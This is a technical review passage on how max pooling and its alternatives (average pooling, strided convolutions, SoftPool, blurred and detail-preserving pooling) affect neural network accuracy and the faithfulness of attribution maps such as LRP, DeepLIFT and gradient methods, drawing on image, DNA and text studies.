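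Dividing the score exactly among the phrases also requires a linear final layer. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) notes that designers can add hidden layers after pooling. Suppose two pooled values are 3 and 2 and a hidden unit computes ReLU(3 + 2 − 4) = 1. Setting either value to zero reduces the output to 0, so each phrase appears responsible for all of it. The switches still identify both phrases, but how credit is divided again depends on the attribution method. Jacovi and colleagues say that nonlinear final layers make a filter's contribution to each class "significantly harder" to determine.

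### Networks that need exact positions

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it has to return its small maps to full size. SegNet, introduced in 2015, shrinks the image with the convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16, then enlarges it with a decoder. It stores the switches at each pooling layer, and the decoder uses them for unpooling, as the deconvnet does, then fills the gaps with convolutions. The switches help SegNet draw accurate boundaries and take little memory, at two bits each. U-Net's copied feature maps preserve more information but take more memory.

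Passing switches forward creates a new problem for attribution. In a classifier, when the maximum moves to another position in a window, only the explanation changes abruptly. In SegNet, the decoder's input also changes abruptly, and a pixel's label can change with it. For example, a window that changes from (2.01, 1.99) to (1.99, 2.01) unpools to (2.01, 0) before the change and (0, 2.01) after it. Backpropagation treats the switches as constants, so the gradient omits the input's effect on them, although much of the boundary detail comes from them.

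A network can also locate things accurately without switches. In *Fully automated image-based estimation of postural point-features in children with cerebral palsy*, Cunningham, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find 13 points on a child's body in images of 256 × 256 pixels. Its last feature maps measured 4 × 4, so neighbouring cells were 64 pixels apart, yet the average error was 4.4 pixels. They chose average pooling because they expected it to preserve positions better, but with max pooling the average error in the angles of body segments was only slightly larger, at 6.9° rather than 6.8°. Training a network to find positions evidently leads its filters to encode them in the pooled values, as happened when Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet for reconstruction.

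Models of DNA face a similar requirement when researchers want a prediction for every letter. BPNet, a model from 2021, takes 1,000 letters and predicts how strongly a binding experiment will register a transcription factor at each one. It has no max pooling. Instead, it widens the receptive field with dilated filters, which leave gaps between the letters they read. A filter of width 3 with dilation d reads the positions i − d, i and i + d, which adds 2d to the receptive field. The first filters are 25 letters wide, and the dilation doubles from 2 to 512 over the next nine layers, so the receptive field is

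25 + 2 · (2 + 4 + … + 512) = 2,069

letters. Every output position can therefore respond to the whole sequence, and every layer keeps one value per letter. DeepLIFT can pass scores back to the individual letters without choosing a winner in any window. Researchers then identify motifs mainly from these scores, since the first filters may contain only fragments.

### Comparisons across architectures

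In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, gradient methods fell furthest behind RISE on the networks with the most max pooling. Englebert and colleagues found the same pattern. Integrated gradients scored 0.13 below RISE on VGG-16 and 0.03 below it on ResNet-50, while gradient × input scored 0.18 and 0.11 below it, respectively. However, gradient methods did very well on deletion and poorly on insertion, and Englebert and colleagues warn that such scores have limited value for comparing very different kinds of method.

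Domeniconi and colleagues found the opposite pattern on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A map scores higher on their measure, ARCC, if removing its top-ranked pixels changes the prediction more than removing the others, if it is sparse, and if it stays similar when recomputed on the image masked by the map.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling layers | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
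| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

All three backward methods did best on VGG11, the network with the most max pooling, and worst on the two networks with none. KernelSHAP, which only runs the network forwards, varied much less. The backward methods may have done better with max pooling partly because it concentrates credit on fewer positions, and sparse maps score higher on ARCC. Methods such as DeepLIFT may also suit ReLU networks better. Swin and ConvNeXt use a different activation function, and on ConvNeXt DeepLIFT scored exactly the same as gradient × input, as expected if DeepLIFT's code had no special rule for that function.

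None of these studies isolates the effect of pooling. VGG and ResNet also differ in depth and skip connections, and the networks without max pooling use different activation functions and normalisation from either of them. Muzellec and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing the pooling layers within a single architecture, but their frequency measurements only show how smooth a gradient is and can't establish whether it assigns importance to the right pixels.

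## Replacing max pooling and the cost in accuracy

Designers could avoid pooling switches by using average pooling or strided convolutions. Whether this makes a network less accurate depends on what max pooling does besides shrinking the feature map.

Max pooling's main benefit should be that it preserves rare, strong responses. Suppose a filter responds with 5 to its pattern and with 0.2 to everything else. In a window of 25 positions, max pooling returns 5 if the pattern appears once and 0.2 if it doesn't appear. Average pooling returns 0.39 and 0.2, which will be harder to distinguish in later layers. In a window of four positions, the averages are 1.4 and 0.2, which still differ clearly. Max pooling should therefore help most with large windows and rare patterns. One weakness is that a single accidental high response determines the output for the whole window, whereas averaging dilutes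 it.

### Strided convolutions on CIFAR-10

Springenberg and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether networks need max pooling at all. They started from three small networks, A, B and C, each with two max pooling layers of stride 2, and trained three variants of each:

- In the first variant, they removed the pooling layers and increased the stride of the preceding convolutions from 1 to 2.
- In the second, they replaced each pooling layer with a new 3 × 3 convolution of stride 2.
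- In the third, they kept the pooling layers and put a new 3 × 3 convolution of stride 1 before each one.

The table shows the share of test images that each network classified wrongly:

| Variant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (original) | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Larger stride alone | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Added strided convolution | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Added convolution, then max pooling | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

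Increasing the stride leaves the number of weights unchanged and raises the error by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from the convolutions themselves, because their windows overlap less when they move in larger steps.

The networks with an added strided convolution did better than the originals, but they also have more weights. Max pooling has none, while a 3 × 3 convolution with 96 input and 96 output maps has 3 · 3 · 96 · 96 = 82,944. The second replacement, with 192 input and 192 output maps, has 331,776. Together they add about 415,000 weights to networks that had roughly a million. The paper lists C as growing only from 1.3 to 1.4 million weights, but its layer sizes imply growth from about 0.95 to 1.37 million. The new layers also make the network deeper and combine different feature maps, which pooling does not do.

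The variant with an added convolution and max pooling has as many weights as the one with strided convolutions, so comparing the two controls for the number of weights. Max pooling was 0.09 percentage points better in A and 0.23 points worse in B and C. On 10,000 test images, 0.23 points is 23 images, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated runs, so the result is best read as a tie. Strided convolutions can match max pooling if the designer accepts the extra weights.

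Springenberg and colleagues suggest that a network large enough for its dataset can learn the necessary invariances with convolutions alone. A much larger network without pooling, trained on heavily altered copies of the images, reached an error of 4.41%, compared with 4.47% for the max-pooled network it was modelled on. On ImageNet, a network without pooling and with a sixth of AlexNet's weights had an error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%. These two networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers call for a more thorough analysis at this scale.

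### Max pooling against average pooling

Average pooling is easier to compare with max pooling because neither has weights. Saeedan, Weber and colleagues, in *Detail-Preserving Pooling in Deep Networks*, trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different ways of shrinking the maps. The table gives the errors:

| Method | VGG | Network in Network | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 8.43% | 10.97% | 6.23% |
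| Max pooling | 7.43% | 9.42% | 6.52% |
| Average pooling | 7.12% | 8.75% | 6.33% |
| Detail-preserving pooling | 7.19% | 8.58% | 6.05% |

VGG, Network in Network and ResNet-110 all performed better with average pooling than with max pooling. The figures are averages of ten runs for VGG and three for Network in Network, and the best of five runs for ResNet-110. On ImageNet, VGG-16 had practically the same error with max pooling (30.40%) as with average pooling (30.36%).

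The newer comparisons suggest that max pooling no longer has an accuracy advantage in image classifiers with small pooling windows, contrary to a common view. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, cites a 2010 study when writing that ample evidence favours max pooling over average pooling. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) also says that max pooling and strided convolutions give better accuracy.

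Strided convolutions did clearly worse than either kind of pooling in two of the three networks. Their error was 1.0 points higher than max pooling's in VGG and 1.5 points higher in Network in Network. In 2025, Du and colleagues and *Bidirectional predictive coding* also reported lower accuracy without max pooling, though neither result shows that average pooling would have done worse than max pooling.

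### A task that needs positions and a model that needs a nonlinearity

Max pooling can also lower accuracy. Crichton, Pyysalo and colleagues (2017), in *A neural network multi-task learning approach to biomedical named entity recognition*, trained a network to find names of things such as genes, chemicals and diseases in scientific text. For each word, the network reads a window of seven words and decides whether the middle one belongs to a name. The researchers tried max pooling after the convolutional layer and found that the network did better without it, though they give no figures. They left it out to preserve the positions of words.

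Positions matter for this task. A filter that detects a gene name followed by "protein" would have the same maximum whether the gene name was the middle word or its neighbour, but only the middle word should get the label. The network is also larger without pooling, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and this may be a second reason for the improvement. A filter three words wide has five responses in a seven-word window, and without pooling the next layer needs weights for all five. The model has only one convolutional layer, so the experiment does not test pooling between convolutional layers.

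An auditory model gives the opposite result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding*, trained a network on unlabeled recordings of English speech. The network alternates six filter layers with six max pooling layers. Its lower layers resembled neurons in the auditory midbrain of animals. Its higher layers responded selectively to groups of speech sounds, such as plosives and nasals, as electrodes on the human auditory cortex do.

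When the researchers removed max pooling and trained the model again, its lower filters became simpler and its higher layers no longer resembled the cortical recordings. Average pooling also gave poor results. The paper shows these results in figures and gives no overall score.

However, this model has no ReLUs or other activation functions. The researchers point out that it would be almost linear without max pooling. Average pooling is also linear, so both changes removed the model's main source of nonlinearity, and a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. The pooling windows also moved one position at a time, so pooling barely shrank the maps. An ordinary convolutional network would still get nonlinearity from its ReLUs after the same change, so the experiment is weak evidence of what max pooling contributes there.

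### What the replacements send backwards

For the window (5, 4.9, 0, 0), the replacements give quite different outputs and gradients:

| Operation | Output | Gradient for the four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average pooling | 2.48 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| SoftPool | 4.92 | 0.56, 0.46, −0.01, −0.01 |
| Detail-preserving pooling, asymmetric | 3.82 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.05, 0.05 |
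| Detail-preserving pooling, symmetric | 2.48 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 |

The rows for detail-preserving pooling use its initial parameter values. Strided convolution and blurred pooling are missing because their outputs also depend on learned weights or on responses outside the window.

**Average pooling** computes

y = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

With average pooling over n responses, every response gets the same gradient, 1/n, whatever the input. LRP's basic rule then divides relevance among the responses in proportion to their values, so the layer needs no special rule.

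**Strided convolution** computes, for output map o,

yₒ = ReLU( Σᵤ Σᵢ θᵢᵤₒ xᵢᵤ )

where u runs over the input maps, i over the positions in the window, and θ stands for the learned weights. If the unit is active, each response gets its weight as its gradient. There are no switches, but the credit for one output spreads over many maps. With 96 maps and a 3 × 3 window, 864 responses share it, whereas max pooling gives it to one response of one known filter. This can make it harder to say which filter was responsible.

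A network without pooling layers can still learn to compute a maximum. For two responses a and b after a ReLU,

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

A strided convolution followed by a ReLU can still compute the maximum of two responses, a and b. It can output ReLU(a − b) and b as two maps, which the next convolution can add. For the responses 5 and 4.9, this gives 0.1 + 4.9 = 5. The gradient is 1 for the larger response and −1 + 1 = 0 for the smaller, as in max pooling, so the ReLU now selects which response gets through. A trained network doesn't have to do this, but the architecture allows it, so removing the pooling layers doesn't guarantee that responses follow the same route through the network for every input.

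### Blurred pooling

Zhang keeps the maximum and changes how the network shrinks the map. Max pooling with a stride of 2 amounts to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. Blurred pooling averages neighbouring maxima before discarding any:

y = Subsample( Blur( Max(x) ) )

A common blur has the weights ¼, ½ and ¼. In Zhang's example, max pooling turns the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1), but if the row moves by one position, the output becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). With the blur, the two outputs are (½, 1, ½, 1) and (¾, ¾, ¾, ¾), which are much closer together.

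In the nine-number example, the feature map after ReLU was (0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0). Max pooling turns the pair (1, 3) into 3 and gives the whole gradient to the 3. Blurred pooling takes the maxima of (0, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 0), which are 1, 3 and 3, and averages them with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to get 2.5. The response of 1 gets a quarter of the gradient and the response of 3 gets three quarters. If the smaller response overtook the larger one, only the middle maximum would come from a different position, so the switch would still happen but would move half of the gradient instead of all of it.

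On ImageNet, the blur raised VGG-16's accuracy from 71.6% to between 72.2% and 72.3%, depending on the blur's width. ResNet-50 improved from 76.2% to as much as 77.0%, but Zhang also blurred the output of that network's strided convolutions. On CIFAR-10, VGG lost a little accuracy when its training included shifted images. With the widest blur, accuracy on shifted test images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%, but two shifted copies of an image got the same label in 98.8% of cases, up from 96.6%.

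*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that the gain in stability was much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For unusual images, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class in up to 20% of cases. None of these figures shows whether attribution maps improve, since stable predictions don't imply accurate maps. Zhang did find that the convolutional filters became smoother.

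### SoftPool

Stergiou, Poppe and Kalliatakis (2021), in *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool*, replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours large responses:

y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

The weights are the same as in softmax-weighted LRP with β = 1. Here the network itself computes the weighted average, so the rule now matches the function the network computes. If LRP treats the weights as fixed, the two large responses in the example get 2.61 and 2.31, which add up to the output of 4.92.

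The gradient is less simple. Stergiou and colleagues describe it as proportional to the weights, but a change in one response also changes all the weights. The exact derivative is

∂y/∂xᵢ = wᵢ(1 + xᵢ − y)

The gradient is negative for any response more than 1 below the output, because raising such a response shifts weight away from the larger ones. In the window (5, 1, 0, 0), the response of 1 gets a gradient of −0.05. A saliency map could therefore show a detected feature as slightly harmful only because there is a stronger response in the same window.

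The table compares the original networks with SoftPool versions on ImageNet:

| Network | Original | SoftPool, swapped in after training | SoftPool, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 70.56% | 71.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 76.60% | 77.35% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.65% | 75.27% | 75.88% |

ResNet-50 has only one max pooling layer, yet changing it raised the accuracy about as much as doubling the number of layers would have. Some of this gain probably comes from different training. The ResNets' original accuracies nearly match those Zhang lists for standard downloadable versions, so the new networks may have had a better training schedule. Different training cannot explain the smaller gains from swapping in SoftPool after training.

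Stergiou and colleagues argue that pooling methods that preserve more information also lead to better accuracy. They measured preservation by shrinking photographs with each method and comparing the results with the originals. With 2 × 2 windows on one collection, SoftPool scored 0.729 for structural similarity, average pooling 0.714 and max pooling 0.685. Although plain average pooling came close to SoftPool on this test, they did not include it in their main accuracy comparison.

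### Detail-preserving pooling

Saeedan and colleagues' method gives more weight to responses that differ from the average of their surroundings. In its simpler version, if m is the average of the window, the output is

y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = α + |xᵢ − m|^λ

apart from a small constant that smooths the absolute value. The network learns α and λ for each feature map. With λ = 0, all weights are equal and the result is average pooling. An asymmetric version rewards only responses above the average, and approaches max pooling if α = 0 and λ becomes very large.

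The symmetric version does not always give strong responses more weight. In the window (5, 4.9, 0, 0), the zeros are about as far from the average as the large responses, so the output is almost the plain average. In (5, 0, 0, 0), the 5 is much farther from the average than the zeros are, and with α and λ at 1 the output is 2.07, compared with an average of 1.25. All responses can receive some gradient, and the gradient changes smoothly when two of them swap places.

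On ImageNet, detail-preserving pooling lowered VGG-16's error from 30.40% to 30.05% and ResNet-50's from 24.23% to 23.42%. For ResNet-50, Saeedan and colleagues also changed the strided convolutions to a stride of 1 and added pooling after those blocks, so the network computed more responses before shrinking the maps. The VGG-16 result therefore better isolates the effect of the pooling operation. The new layers made VGG-16's training about 20% slower.

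The learned parameters also indicate where a network benefits from taking a maximum. In VGG on CIFAR-10 with the asymmetric version, the lower pooling layers behaved more like max pooling and the later ones more like average pooling. Replacing max pooling only in the later layers could therefore remove the largest jumps in attribution with little loss of accuracy, since credit moves furthest there when a different input becomes the maximum. Saeedan and colleagues did not test this combination or examine attribution maps.

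### Measured and presumed gains in attribution

The studies of blurred pooling, SoftPool and detail-preserving pooling measured accuracy, stability or image similarity, so it is only a presumption that these methods' smoother gradients lead to more faithful maps. For average pooling between layers, Muzellec and colleagues measured only how smooth the gradient was. Herdt and colleagues measured faithfulness after replacing strided convolutions and got mixed results.

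*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own attribution maps. The paper compares these maps with those from Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion by removing pixels and tracking the classifier's accuracy. All the methods did better than random removal. When up to 20% of the pixels were removed, RISE and occlusion usually did best, so perturbation methods were still useful for a network designed for attribution. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any pooling operation.

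### A DNA model without max pooling

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) trains a network with a pooling operation chosen to aid attribution. The network predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 types of embryonic cell. Accessible DNA is open to transcription factors, so the network should learn their motifs. The researchers then look for filters that carry information about differences between cell types, and use a form of LRP to find which patterns these filters detect.

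The network reads 512 letters and has five convolutional layers:

| Layer | Filters | Filter width | Pooling after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 21 | Average, window 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 5 | Average, window 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 3 | Average, window 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 5 | Average, window 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | Global average |

A single linear layer turns the 32 averages into 12 predictions. The network is small, with 95,468 weights and biases. The researchers also left out batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, because they found that it distorted the relevance scores.

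They write that they excluded max pooling because it breaks "clean relevance conservation". This is wrong about the total relevance, which winner-take-all conserves exactly. Their own software's rule for average pooling loses a little, because a small constant that prevents division by zero scaled all scores by about 0.9995 in their simulation, but this loss is harmless. A better reason to use average pooling is that it removes the switches and the need to choose a rule for dividing the credit.

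Other steps limit how precisely the maps locate a motif. In the first convolutional layer, the researchers use a rule that spreads relevance evenly over all the inputs of a filter, here 21 letters. By comparison, a change in which input was largest in a max pooling layer would have moved the credit by one letter in the first pooling layer and by eight in the fourth. The maps then keep only the score of the letter present at each position and discard the scores of the other three. So the final maps don't conserve relevance either, although this shouldn't affect which patterns stand out.

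On two chromosomes held out from the training data, the predictions had a mean correlation of 0.62 with the measurements. A simple baseline, a linear model fitted to counts of short letter sequences, reached 0.44. For differences between cell types, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.25. The researchers also used these chromosomes to choose the best version of the network during training, so the figures may be slightly too high.

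The comparison shows that a network with average pooling can learn much more than the baseline. But the paper reports no results for a version with max pooling, so we can't tell whether average pooling lowered accuracy, or by how much. The baseline can't substitute for that version because it only counts short sequences, which makes it too different from the network.

The procedure selected 112 of 352 filters, and these look biologically plausible. Patterns from the first layer matched factors known to be active in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the embryo's inner layer. This supports the method as a whole, but a max-pooled network might have matched them equally well.

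### Changing the network or only the backward pass

Changing only the backward pass is the practical option for a network already in use, because it needs no retraining and leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim and colleagues' proportional sharing, for example, made the maps smoother. But as with any soft rule, the map no longer describes exactly what the network computes.

Changing the network removes this mismatch, but the explanation then applies to the new network. It may reveal little about the old one even if both are equally accurate, since Koo and Eddy's networks learned very different filters at nearly the same accuracy. A hospital can't check a max-pooled classifier with maps from a retrained, average-pooled version.

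Average pooling is a reasonable first choice for a new network with small windows. It adds no weights, and in Saeedan and colleagues' image classifiers it did at least as well as max pooling. When windows are large and patterns are rare, taking the maximum is more likely to matter for accuracy, so it makes sense to train both versions before deciding.

One can also replace the pooling operation in a trained network without retraining it, as Stergiou and colleagues did with SoftPool. The filters stay the same, and LRP can follow the weighted average that the modified network computes. One can run both versions on the same image and use the relevance map only if their class scores are close. This probably works best in a ResNet, which has a single max pooling layer. In VGG-16, each of the five replacements would change the input to the next, and the scores could differ much more.
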